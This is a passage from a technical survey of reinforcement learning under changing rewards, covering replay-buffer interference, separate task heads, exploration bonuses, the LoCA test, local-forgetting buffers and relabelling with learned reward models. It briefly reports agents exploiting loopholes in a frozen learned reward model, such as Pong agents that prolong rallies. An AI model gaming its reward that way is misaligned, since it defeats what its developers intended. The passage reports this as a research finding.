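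The averaging formula predicts roughly this. The standard pendulum reward subtracts the square of the angle to the target, along with small penalties for speed and force. If the two new tasks keep that form, resting at one of the targets costs nothing in one task and $180^2 = 32{,}400$ in the other, or 16,200 on average. Resting at 0° costs $90^2 = 8{,}100$ in both. On a scale where the right target is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the upright position is worth 0.75 in either task, so it plays the part of action C in the three-action example. If a share $w$ of the records comes from the +90° task, the best angle between the targets is

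$$\theta^* = 90^\circ\,(2w-1),$$

which is 0° at $w = 1/2$ and 30° at $w = 2/3$.

This case is only partly analogous to a corrected reward. Kessler and colleagues judged the agent on both tasks, so its older labels were still right for the task that produced them, but the agent had no input that identified the task. An agent that must choose one angle for both tasks does best on average at 0°. When a developer replaces a faulty reward, only the new one counts, so the average is wrong however accurately the network fits it. Deleting old data would make the pendulum agent lose one of its tasks, whereas after a correction the developer no longer wants the old behaviour.

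### Interference and forgetting

Continual-learning researchers have mostly studied *forgetting*, in which performance on an old task falls while the network learns a new one. Kessler and colleagues distinguish this from *interference*, in which two tasks are incompatible for the same model. The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep training on old data, but when tasks interfere, more old data only shifts the trade-off between performance on one task and performance on the other.

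They first show the difference without reinforcement learning. Each image in a dataset contains two handwritten digits, one near the top and one near the bottom. The first task is to name one digit and the second is to name the other, so the inputs are the same and only the labels differ. A network with one shared output forgot the first task almost completely, even with established methods for preventing forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Using a separate output layer for each task solved the problem.

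Their general condition for interference is that two tasks have the same range of inputs but different average outputs, and the model assumes Gaussian noise. Fitting such a model means minimising squared error, so this is equivalent to the earlier averaging result.

### OWL: one output head per task

OWL extends separate output layers to reinforcement learning. The tasks share the lower layers of the network, and each has its own *head*, a final linear layer that produces the values for that task. EWC limits changes to the shared weights that matter for earlier tasks. OWL empties the replay buffer at every task change, so data from one task never trains another task's head. The method requires knowing during training when the task changes.

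OWL does not receive the task's identity at test time, so it treats the choice of head as a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. At each step it samples a head, acts on it, and compares the reward with what that head predicted. Heads that predict well become more likely to be sampled. On the pendulum, OWL did well when it was given the task's identity, and almost as well when the bandit had to infer it.

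The larger tests used grid-world mazes in which the agent sees only a small area around itself and earns a reward for reaching a green tile. One set had five mazes, each with a wall to cross. The other had three of these and two in which the agent needs a key to open a door. Training cycled through each set three times, with 750,000 steps per maze in each cycle. Exp Replay had a buffer of 4 million transitions, slightly more than one full cycle. The final success rates over ten seeds were as follows.

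| Agent | Five wall mazes | Three wall mazes, two key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exp Replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, task identity given | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, bandit chooses the head | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, task identity given | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Full Rehearsal | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Full Rehearsal, in the last row, has a separate head for each task, as OWL does, but it also keeps a separate buffer for each task and spends about a quarter of its updates on tasks other than the current one. The agent therefore trained on old experience throughout and still solved nearly everything. Keeping old data did no visible harm as long as each record trained only the head for its own task.

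These mazes are weaker evidence about reward changes than the pendulum is, since the walls and openings move from maze to maze but the reward rule stays the same. The conflict arises because the agent's limited view can look identical in two mazes that require different actions.

The bandit's contribution is also less certain than that of the separate heads. Choosing a head at random at every step worked fairly well. The bandit did better on the five wall mazes (p = 0.06), but there was no significant difference on the mixed set. Always choosing the head with the highest predicted value failed, which isn't surprising, because a head can wrongly predict a high value in a maze it has never trained on.

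### A goal that moves

Mixing rewards can make the learner settle between the goals, as it does with the pendulum, where the penalty grows with distance and a position between the targets is tolerable in both tasks. But if the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else, stopping halfway earns nothing. The average of two such rewards has a peak at each goal, so the learner should head for whichever goal is easier to reach or has more records in the buffer.

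Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) ran a small test of this kind in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, DreamerV2, uses a replay buffer to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. The agent trained for a million steps in a grid of four rooms, then for another million with only the goal moved.

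In three of the four seeds, the agent only ever solved one of the two tasks. In the fourth, it alternated between solving and not solving each one. This is consistent with an average that has two peaks, but there were only four seeds and no comparison run with an emptied buffer. An agent that keeps returning to the old goal may also fail because it never finds the new one, much as the greedy learner never tried B.

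The paper lists this interference as a limitation of its main method, Continual-Dreamer. The method deliberately keeps an even sample of all past experience, which works well when each task has its own states. It isn't meant to handle a reward that changes in states the agent has already visited.

### Exploration bonuses are out of date by design

Some rewards change at every step without anyone intervening. An *exploration bonus* rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. A common form is

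$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Agents usually compute the exploration bonus when they collect a transition, add it to the task reward and store the sum. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the buffer then holds rewards from a mixture of all past bonus functions, and a learner that ignores this maximises the return under that mixture.

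If the buffer keeps everything, the stored bonuses for one state average 0.186 after 100 visits, nearly twice the current bonus of 0.1. The ratio approaches 2 as the visits add up. The average also falls with every visit, so the same state still looks more novel when two are compared, but the distortion matters when the agent weighs novelty against a task reward. If a reward of 0.15 is available elsewhere, the current bonus falls below it at the 45th visit, but the average of the stored bonuses stays above it until about the 159th. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, describe the same tendency for bonuses to persist in the value estimate, so that agents explore too much and may oscillate between neighbouring states.

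Whitney and colleagues' method, DEEP, computes the bonus when the learner uses a record instead of when the agent collects it. It also trains two policies from the same buffer, one on task rewards alone and one on bonuses alone, so an outdated bonus can't distort the task policy. On four standard control tasks, adding a bonus to the reward in the usual way made SAC much worse on two and no better on the others. DEEP matched plain SAC or slightly improved on it, and learned much faster on versions with sparse rewards. But DEEP also updates its exploration policy more often and uses optimistic value estimates for untried actions, so its gains can't be attributed to the fresh bonuses alone.

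A similar separation helps with language models. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained an "explorer" model with a novelty bonus, kept only its correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate student on them without the bonus. When they instead added the bonus directly to the reward of a single model, its answers became more diverse but its scores on general-knowledge tests fell. They attribute the drop to the fact that rewards for mathematics don't reflect damage to other abilities, and their explanation doesn't involve outdated bonuses.

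### SOFE: making a changing reward stationary

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) change what the agent observes rather than the bonus. They reason that a reward can seem to change only because the agent can't see what it depends on. For example, if a task gives one reward on odd steps and another on even steps, an agent that doesn't know whether the step is odd or even will see the reward keep changing. With that fact added to the state, the reward follows a fixed rule.

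For the bonus above, the missing information is the table of visit counts. It is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the bonus depends on the agent's history only through these counts. The method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), gives them to the network as part of the state:

$$\hat s_t = (o_t, \phi_t), \qquad r_t = B(\hat s_t, a_t, \hat s_{t+1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the ordinary observation, $\phi_t$ holds the counts, and $B$ is a function that never changes. In a replay buffer, a first visit labelled 1 and a hundredth visit labelled 0.1 would normally conflict. Under SOFE they are different inputs, and both labels remain correct indefinitely.

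The counts also change predictably, unlike a grader that a developer decides to patch. Each visit adds one to the count for the state the agent has just entered, so the agent can learn that visiting a room now makes it less rewarding later.

The main experiments compare the same bonus with and without the counts as input. In mazes with no task reward, agents with the counts generally covered more ground. In a maze whose only reward required 75 coordinated actions, agents with no bonus never reached the goal. PPO, A2C (another on-policy method) and a version of PPO with memory came close to the best possible performance, but only with SOFE. The version with memory needed SOFE even though its network could in principle have learned to count for itself.

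However, PPO and A2C don't use a replay buffer, so removing stale labels can't explain their improvement. It must come from making the current reward predictable, or from the counts being useful in themselves. To test how trained agents use the counts, Creus Castanyer and colleagues entered false ones that marked every state but one as visited. The agents headed straight for the remaining state, so they evidently also use the counts to find unexplored places. The SAC runs are more relevant to replay because SAC trains on stored experience. In a large 3D world, SAC also covered more of the map with the counts than without them, over six seeds.

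SOFE had mixed results against DeRL, a rival method that trains separate policies for exploring and for earning the task reward. On the largest of five versions of a hard exploration task, SOFE scored 0.42 and DeRL 0.10 when both used DQN, although the scores varied widely. When both used A2C, DeRL did better on four of the five versions.

### Giving the network the reward version

Separate heads and SOFE are both ways of *conditioning*: the prediction depends on which reward applies. For a reward that changes in discrete steps, each record can store its reward version $k$, and the network can take $k$ as an extra input. The target in Q-learning becomes

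$$r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', k).$$

With squared error, the network still learns an average, but only over records with the same version. In the three-action example, it therefore chooses B rather than the compromise C when given the new version, even if 90% of the records in the buffer are old.

Conditioning keeps old labels out of the new estimates, but it doesn't provide new labels. Just after the change, the network has no data for the new version, and its first estimates may resemble the old values because the two versions share most of their weights. The agent still has to try B, or someone has to relabel the old attempts.

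A description of what changed in the reward is more useful to the network than an arbitrary version number, because the network can infer little about version 8 from the first seven if they are only numbered. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies agents with several objectives whose relative importance changes during training, and makes the current weights an input to the Q-network. The buffer stores a separate reward for each objective, so the learner can compute the total under any weights. According to the survey *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), the algorithm scores each sampled record under both the current weights and some earlier ones, which helps it learn the new balance without losing the old policies.

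The delivery robot could do the same by recording minutes travelled and lobby entries separately. When the manager adds the penalty, the weight on lobby entries rises from 0 to 5, and every old trip can be rescored correctly. A network trained with weights of 0 and 5 might also generalise reasonably well to a weight of 3. This approach works only if the robot recorded the penalised quantity during the old trips.

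The agent must also know which version of the reward applies when it acts. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) call task identities and boundaries privileged information, and want a continually learning agent to infer any change from its own history instead. OWL's bandit does part of this at test time, but OWL's training still depends on known boundaries.

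A developer who patches a grader has an easier problem, because the change is known. The training system has to store each score with the version of the grader that produced it, which in an asynchronous run may differ from the version in use when the trainer reads the record. When the agent acts, it is always given the newest version as input.

If the old reward was simply a mistake, though, conditioning seems roundabout. The network uses part of its capacity to learn to do well under a reward that nobody wants, and anyone who sets the input back to the old version may get the old behaviour. Conditioning makes more sense when an earlier reward may return, as in the pendulum tasks, or when experience under one version helps the network learn another.

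## A reward that changes in one place: selective forgetting in the buffer

Many reward corrections affect only a small part of what the agent has learned. When the building manager penalises the lobby, the robot's records of the stairs and the mail room are still accurate. If the old reward was a mistake, deleting every record that carries it would remove the error, but the robot would have to learn the building again. Ideally, the learner would lose only the wrong labels, without anyone having to tell it which ones they are.

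### The LoCA test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), of whether an agent can cope with such a change. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers distinguish habits, which repeat whatever was rewarded before, from deliberate choices, which depend on working out the consequences. Reinforcement learning has a corresponding distinction between model-free agents and model-based ones, such as DreamerV2, which use a world model.

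Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to the following steps.

1. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2, and everything else pays 0. Around T1 is a small area, the T1-zone, which the agent can enter but not leave.
2. In Phase 1, each episode starts at a random place anywhere in the environment. The agent trains until it does nearly as well as possible, which from most places means going to T1.
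3. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent gets no signal of the change. Every training episode now starts inside the T1-zone, so the agent meets the new reward again and again but sees nothing else.
4. In both phases, the experimenters regularly pause learning and measure the average return from starting points all over the environment. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both phases.

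The drop at T1 changes the best action almost everywhere. Take an agent that is $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2. In Phase 1 it should go to T1 if

$$4\gamma^{d_1} > 2\gamma^{d_2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d_1 - d_2 < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in a grid of 25 by 4 cells. The right-hand side is then about 22.8, so T1 is the better choice even when it is 22 steps further away than T2. In Phase 2, the rewards for T1 and T2 are 1 and 2, so T2 is the better choice even when it is 22 steps further away than T1.

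To pass, the agent has to combine its new knowledge that T1 gives a reward of 1 with what it learned long ago, that T2 gives 2 and how to get there. The test isolates this ability to apply new information in places the agent hasn't recently visited. Sarsa, a model-free method that updates values only along the path it takes, fails because it keeps heading for T1 from everywhere outside the zone. The original version of the test added a third phase, in which the agent could train everywhere again, and counted the training steps lost before it reliably went to T2. In the small grid, an agent with a full table of rewards and transitions lost no steps, even at a tenth of its usual learning rate, while Q-learning lost about 39,500.

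The test is deliberately limited. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, call it an analytical tool rather than a benchmark, and note that it doesn't measure exploration or other kinds of adaptation. It also doesn't reward remembering the old task, since the agent has to forget that T1 once gave a reward of 4. Meinert and colleagues consider a single local reward change too narrow to show that an agent can revise its knowledge selectively in general.

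An agent can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the rewards in its buffer. MuZero, a well-known planning agent, did not adapt effectively when van Seijen and colleagues tested it. Wan and colleagues suspect that one cause is the estimate of each state's value that MuZero stores with the experience and uses in later updates. In Phase 2, every stored reward outside the T1-zone is still correct, but the stored values are still based on a reward of 4 at T1, so correcting the rewards alone would not fix them.

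### Interference or forgetting

Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet on Reacher, a task in which the agent uses camera images to move a two-jointed arm to a target. One version of each agent kept all its experience, while the other emptied its buffer at the start of Phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. Neither version of either agent adapted.

When the old data stayed, they interfered with the new. If a share $w$ of the labels at T1 are new, their average is

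$$4(1-w) + w = 4 - 3w ,$$

which stays above T2's reward of 2 until two thirds of the labels are new. In the later experiments by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, DreamerV2 with a large FIFO buffer still predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2, which is what an even mix would give. The damage can also outlast the restriction to the T1-zone. Wan and colleagues let DreamerV2 train everywhere again under the new reward, with the old data still in its buffer, and it stayed with T1 even after much longer training.

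With an emptied buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the new reward at T1 correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the environment. Training on the T1-zone alone had also changed the network's predictions for everywhere else, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A table of values would not have this problem. Wan and colleagues got a linear agent to pass by using features that let each state influence only a few others, but a neural version of the same agent failed.

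So a large buffer keeps the wrong reward, and a small one loses correct knowledge. A medium-sized FIFO buffer doesn't solve this, because FIFO evicts records only by age. The old T1 labels are as old as the T2 records, so the buffer drops both during the same period.

There is a temporary way through, though. In Phase 2 all new samples come from the T1-zone, so the new labels there can outnumber the old ones while many records from elsewhere remain. Suppose a full buffer of $W$ records has 20% of them in the T1-zone when Phase 2 begins. After $m$ more steps, the share of new labels in the zone is

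$$w = \frac{m}{m + 0.2\,(W-m)} ,$$

which passes two thirds at $m \approx 0.29W$. At that point 71% of the records from outside the zone are still there, and the agent may well do the right thing. Later it will have too few of them.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world. They trained an agent for 300,000 steps in Phase 1 and 1.5 million in Phase 2, using FIFO buffers of several sizes. With the two largest buffers, which held 900,000 and 1.8 million samples, the agent reached nearly the best return early in Phase 2, but its performance then declined. They attribute the decline to the loss of Phase 1 samples. That explanation fits the 900,000-sample buffer, but the larger one could hold every sample from the run. Dilution is a more likely cause there, since by the end five sixths of the samples came from the T1-zone and random batches contained few of the others.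 *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) treats this imbalance as a separate problem that can occur even when the buffer contains all the right data.

### Evicting the oldest neighbour

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose a buffer called LoFo, for *local forgetting*. When a new sample arrives, LoFo looks for stored samples from nearby states and, if there are enough of them, discards the oldest. Samples from other places stay, whatever their age.

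"Nearby" means reachable in few actions. Two spots on either side of a wall are close on a map, but they may be many actions apart. To learn this distance, the agent first behaves at random for a while, 100,000 steps in most of the experiments. A network $f_\theta$ then learns to turn each state into a vector, so that states one action apart get similar vectors and other states get different ones. For a state $s$, its successor $s'$ and a set of randomly chosen other states $\bar s$, the loss is

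$$\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(s')\rVert^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s}\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\bar s)\rVert^2\Big)^2 .$$

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes the other states away until their squared distances add up to about $\beta$, a constant the designer sets. The network stays fixed after this initial training.

From then on, each new sample $(s, a, r, s')$ goes through the same procedure:

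1. Compute $d(s, s_i) = \lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(s_i)\rVert$ for the starting state $s_i$ of every stored sample.
2. Collect the samples with $d(s,s_i) < D_{\text{local}}$. These are the neighbours.
3. If there are at least $N_{\text{local}}$ neighbours, discard the oldest one.
4. Add the new sample.

Suppose $D_{\text{local}} = 0.1$ and $N_{\text{local}} = 3$. The agent has just reached T1 at step 1,001 and received a reward of 1. Its buffer holds five samples.

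| Stored at step | Place | Reward | Distance from new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | next to T2 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 310 | next to T1 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 450 | halfway | 0 | 0.90 |
| 720 | next to T1 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 980 | next to T1 | 1 | 0.04 |

Three samples are within 0.1, so LoFo discards the oldest of them, from step 310. The average label at T1 falls from 3 to 2. One more visit removes the sample from step 720 and brings the average to 1. A FIFO buffer would have first discarded the sample from step 120, the only record of the reward at T2.

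In a full neighbourhood, $N_{\text{local}}$ new visits replace all the old labels, however large the whole buffer is. LoFo doesn't need to detect that the reward has changed, because it evicts neighbours all the time. Where the reward hasn't changed, it replaces one correct label with another. Because each neighbourhood has a size limit, a long stay in the T1-zone can't dilute the rest of the data.

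Within a neighbourhood, however, LoFo is a small FIFO buffer, and its distance measure compares states and ignores actions. The greedy learner from the three-action example would therefore lose its records of B here too. The agent in the grid-world and hill-climbing experiments was at little risk of this because it acted at random half the time.

### What LoFo achieved

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first tested LoFo with deep Dyna-Q, a simple agent that learns a neural model of its environment and trains a Q-network on the model's predictions. The tasks were the small grid world and MountainCar, in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. In MountainCar, T1 is at the top of the hill, and the agent reaches T2 by being nearly still at the bottom. They then tested LoFo with PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher. Each result comes from ten runs.

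| Task and agent | Buffer | Outcome in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, deep Dyna-Q | FIFO, 4.5 million samples (the best size) | does not adapt |
| | LoFo, about 30,000 | near the best return |
| Grid world, deep Dyna-Q | FIFO, 900,000 and 1.8 million | near the best return, then declines |
| | FIFO, 25,600 | does not adapt |
| | LoFo, about 25,600 | near the best return |
| Reacher, DreamerV2 | FIFO, large | predicts about 2.5 for T1, does not adapt |
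| | FIFO, small | predicts about 1 for T1, forgets T2 |
| | LoFo | predicts about 1 for T1, near the best return |

PlaNet on Reacher showed the same pattern, as did DreamerV2 on a harder version in which the targets move from episode to episode.

The grid world gives the cleanest comparison because one of the FIFO buffers was the same size as LoFo's. The benefit must therefore come from which samples LoFo keeps, not how many. A control on MountainCar supports this conclusion. A *reservoir* buffer, which keeps a uniform random selection of everything the agent has seen, also failed to adapt. It retains old data in general, including the old labels at T1, and it too fills up with samples from the T1-zone as Phase 2 goes on.

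PlaNet and DreamerV2 needed a modified version of LoFo because they learn from sequences rather than single transitions, and removing one step would break the sequence. When this version evicts a state, it blanks only the outdated reward stored at that step, and the training loss skips the reward prediction there. The images and actions remain, so the network can still learn from them how the arm moves.

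Alver and colleagues developed a method that adapted much faster than LoFo on the same tasks. It divides the environment into regions and gives each region its own head for predicting rewards, much as OWL has a head for each task. When an unfamiliar reward appears, the agent clears the stored samples for that region and retrains only that head. Unlike LoFo, it doesn't need to compare each new sample with the whole buffer. But the agent finds its regions by grouping states with similar rewards, and these tasks have just three clearly separate reward levels. It is less obvious how to divide an environment where rewards vary smoothly.

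### Clearing the whole buffer

Local eviction is worthwhile because most of the old data are still correct. When a change affects every state, deleting nearly everything can work well. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained a simulated walker with DreamerV3, doubled gravity, and cut the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. The average return later in training was 459, compared with 256 for the full buffer. The walker also kept gathering experience wherever it needed to go, unlike an agent confined to the T1-zone. When gravity rose to only 1.5 times normal, the return levelled off at about 716 with the cleared buffer, while the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900.

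These experiments changed the physics, not the reward, but deleting useful data should do similar harm in both cases. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this harm on a walking task in which nothing changed. Restricting replay to the newest 10,000 transitions lowered the return from 936 to 735.

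### Where LoFo's assumptions hold

All the LoFo experiments used environments that are easy to explore. The distance network learns from random behaviour. In a harder environment, a random policy might never reach the places that matter, so the distances there would be unreliable. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The distance also stays fixed after the initial phase, which is fine if only rewards change. But if someone builds a wall, two states that were once one action apart may now be twenty apart, and LoFo would still treat them as neighbours. The original experiments changed only the reward. Alver and colleagues later made rewards noisy and the floor of the T1-zone slippery, and found a broadly similar pattern, so small changes to the dynamics may be tolerable.

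Planning was also easy, since reaching a target in Reacher takes about 25 actions on average. Over longer distances, an agent with a perfect reward model might still fail to work out that it should turn round. Smaller values of the neighbourhood size, $D_{\text{local}}$, worked better in the tests that varied it. This makes sense because a neighbourhood that extends well beyond the T1-zone would let new samples from inside the zone push out correct samples from outside it.

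### Places the agent no longer visits

LoFo discards an old label only when a new sample arrives nearby. In the LoCA test this always happens, because the experimenters place the agent next to the change. An agent that chooses its own path may never go near the change, and the old labels would then stay in the buffer.

Whether it does depends largely on the direction of the change. The greedy learner soon found out that A had become worse, but never that B had become better. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to avoid the lobby, and the manager then drops the penalty. The robot takes the corridor and collects no new lobby records, so the old −6 label stays in a LoFo buffer indefinitely, whereas a FIFO buffer would eventually discard it.

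Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, measured how strong this asymmetry can be. Their agent plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, whose developers regularly change the rules. One update weakened a card that the agent had been taking three times out of four. The rate at which it took the card halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The researchers then restored the original rule. Before any retraining, the agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. During further training, it continued to avoid the card for roughly another 200 million decisions, and needed 400 to 500 million to return to about half its former rate. The recovery began only because the game sometimes put a copy in the agent's hand.

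This agent trains with PPO and has no replay buffer, so the old preference persisted in its weights and no eviction rule could have helped. The agent needed to try the card again, which takes exploration, and LoFo also depends on exploration for new samples. A bonus for visiting neighbourhoods whose newest sample is old could encourage this, but the agent would also make many visits to places where the reward is still low.

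Relabelling the stored samples doesn't depend on new visits. In the LoCA test, a single pass through the buffer would change every reward of 4 at T1 to 1 and leave the other records alone. The agent would need no distance network and would lose no data. Relabelling would correct the robot's lobby records just as easily, even though the robot hasn't been there for months.

But someone has to know that the reward has changed and be able to compute the new reward from the data in the buffer. LoFo needs only the rewards that the agent receives during training. If the robot's reward were a rating from the person receiving the parcel, and people on one floor became harder to please, there would be no function for recomputing the rewards of old deliveries. LoFo could still gradually replace the outdated ratings for that floor as the robot made new deliveries there.

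## Relabelling the buffer when the reward model is retrained

A learned reward model is a network that maps an observation to a number, so it can score old experience as easily as new. It changes whenever it is trained on more feedback, so the stored rewards regularly need relabelling.

### Why early systems avoided replay

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari agents without giving them a reward function. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while training the agents to maximise the model's predicted reward. The reward changed during training because they kept updating the model with new comparisons.

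"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used two on-policy methods, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, because they tolerate a reward that changes during training. An on-policy agent discards each batch soon after scoring it, so old scores have little chance to build up.

This didn't remove two other risks, neither of which involves stored data. TRPO relies on a limit on the size of each policy update to keep the agent exploring, but the agent may still explore too little when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's bonus for randomness, the only setting they changed from its usual value. In Atari, they also trained the reward model before the agent started training, because an agent that followed an untrained reward model might irreversibly learn a bad policy.

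Fixing the reward at the start of training would have prevented later changes, but it worked badly. A reward model trained only on early comparisons captured just part of the task. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

### A buffer without rewards

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined a learned reward with a replay buffer. Their agent was a version of DQN, and each stored transition had the form

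$$(o_t,\; a_t,\; \gamma_{t+1},\; o_{t+1}),$$

which contains the observation, the action, the discount factor and the next observation, but no reward. Each time the learner drew a batch, the current reward model scored it. No label could go out of date, because the buffer held none.

The reward model changed every 100,000 steps, and the buffer held a million of the agent's transitions. If the agent had stored each reward with its transition, as is usual, a full buffer would have mixed labels from about ten versions of the reward model.

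Ibarz and colleagues also froze the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Agents trained on a frozen model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model changed 500 times during training. In three games they did much worse, because they found loopholes that new feedback could no longer close. So replay can work with a changing reward if the labels are fresh. The experiment doesn't measure how much stale labels would have hurt performance, since no agent trained on them.

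Each transition's stored priority still depended on old rewards. The agent used error-based prioritised replay, and it updated a transition's priority only when it added or drew that transition. Suppose the old reward model scored a transition at 0 and the agent predicted 0. Its priority would be very low. If the next reward model scores the transition at 1, the error is now large, but the priority stays low until the learner draws it. The transition will have the correct label when it is drawn, but that may not happen for a long time.

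### PEBBLE

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) stored rewards in the buffer and relabelled all of them after every change to the reward model. Their agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy method from the pendulum experiment.

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with no task. It receives a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has seen, $r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log\lVert s - s^{k}\rVert$, where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. It stores each transition with this bonus as the label.
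2. At regular intervals, a teacher compares pairs of clips from the agent's experience. The agent usually picks pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hard to predict.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The new reward model rescores every transition in the buffer.
5. The agent continues to act and to learn from random batches, and labels new transitions with the current model. At the next interval it returns to step 2.

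In step 3 the model has to turn choices into numbers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a teacher is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. For clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ and a reward model $\hat r$,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} .$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the teacher should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the average of $-\log P$ for the choices that the teacher actually made. The critic then minimises

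$$\big(Q(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, including SAC's bonus for randomness. Step 4 replaces the middle term for every record at once.

The first relabelling makes the largest change because, until then, the labels measure novelty, not progress on the task. Relabelling turns the exploration data into ordinary training data for a task the agent hadn't been given when it collected them.

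The teacher's comparisons don't need relabelling. A preference for one clip over another remains valid when the reward model changes, and the reward model is only the current best explanation of all the preferences so far. Relabelling the buffer therefore takes little human effort, because a reward model trained on one set of comparisons can rescore all of it.

### Two models can agree and still conflict

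Two learned reward models can agree on every comparison but give quite different scores. This is a further problem, and one that hand-written rewards usually don't have. It can happen because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result of the formula above when the clips are equally long.

Suppose an old model gives a good action 0.6 and a poor one 0.4, and its successor gives them 0.1 and −0.1. Both prefer the good action by 0.2. But the agent has been choosing the good action more often lately, so 90% of that action's records have new labels, against 10% for the poor one. The average labels are

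$$0.1(0.6) + 0.9(0.1) = 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9(0.4) + 0.1(-0.1) = 0.35 .$$

The learner now ranks the poor action above the better one, although neither reward model does. The same reversal occurred with the two lobbies, but here the intended task has not changed.

Both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues normalised their rewards to an average of zero, which limits such shifts but doesn't eliminate them. Ibarz and colleagues computed the average over all the clips that the annotator had compared. As the agent improves, better clips join the set and raise its average, so an old clip's normalised score tends to fall. Relabelling fully solves this problem because it gives every record a score from the same model on the same scale.

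### Training with old labels

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with and without relabelling on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. A scripted teacher made 1,400 comparisons, 70 every 20,000 steps, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. These 20 sessions spanned roughly 400,000 steps, so an unrelabelled buffer could have accumulated labels from about 20 reward models. Over ten runs, relabelling significantly improved the return. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster still and raised the final return further.

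This ablation is direct evidence that old labels did harm, though from only one task. It doesn't show whether the harm came from real changes in what the model rewarded or from shifts in its scale. With the same number of comparisons, the full method matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method built on PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The two methods differ in more than relabelling, so the ablation is better evidence of its effect.

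Muslimani and Taylor (2024) ran a narrower test in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SDP, starts with 50,000 transitions from a random policy and gives them all a reward of zero, assuming that random behaviour is nearly worthless. SDP first trains the reward model on these transitions, then adds them to the agent's buffer. Each new reward model later rescores them, as in PEBBLE.

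In one experiment, Muslimani and Taylor left the zero labels unchanged for the whole run while a simulated teacher rated clips of a walking robot, and performance suffered. If the buffer discarded nothing, the records with these labels fell from half of the buffer after 50,000 steps of training to one eleventh at the end of the 500,000-step run, so even a shrinking share of fixed labels can matter.

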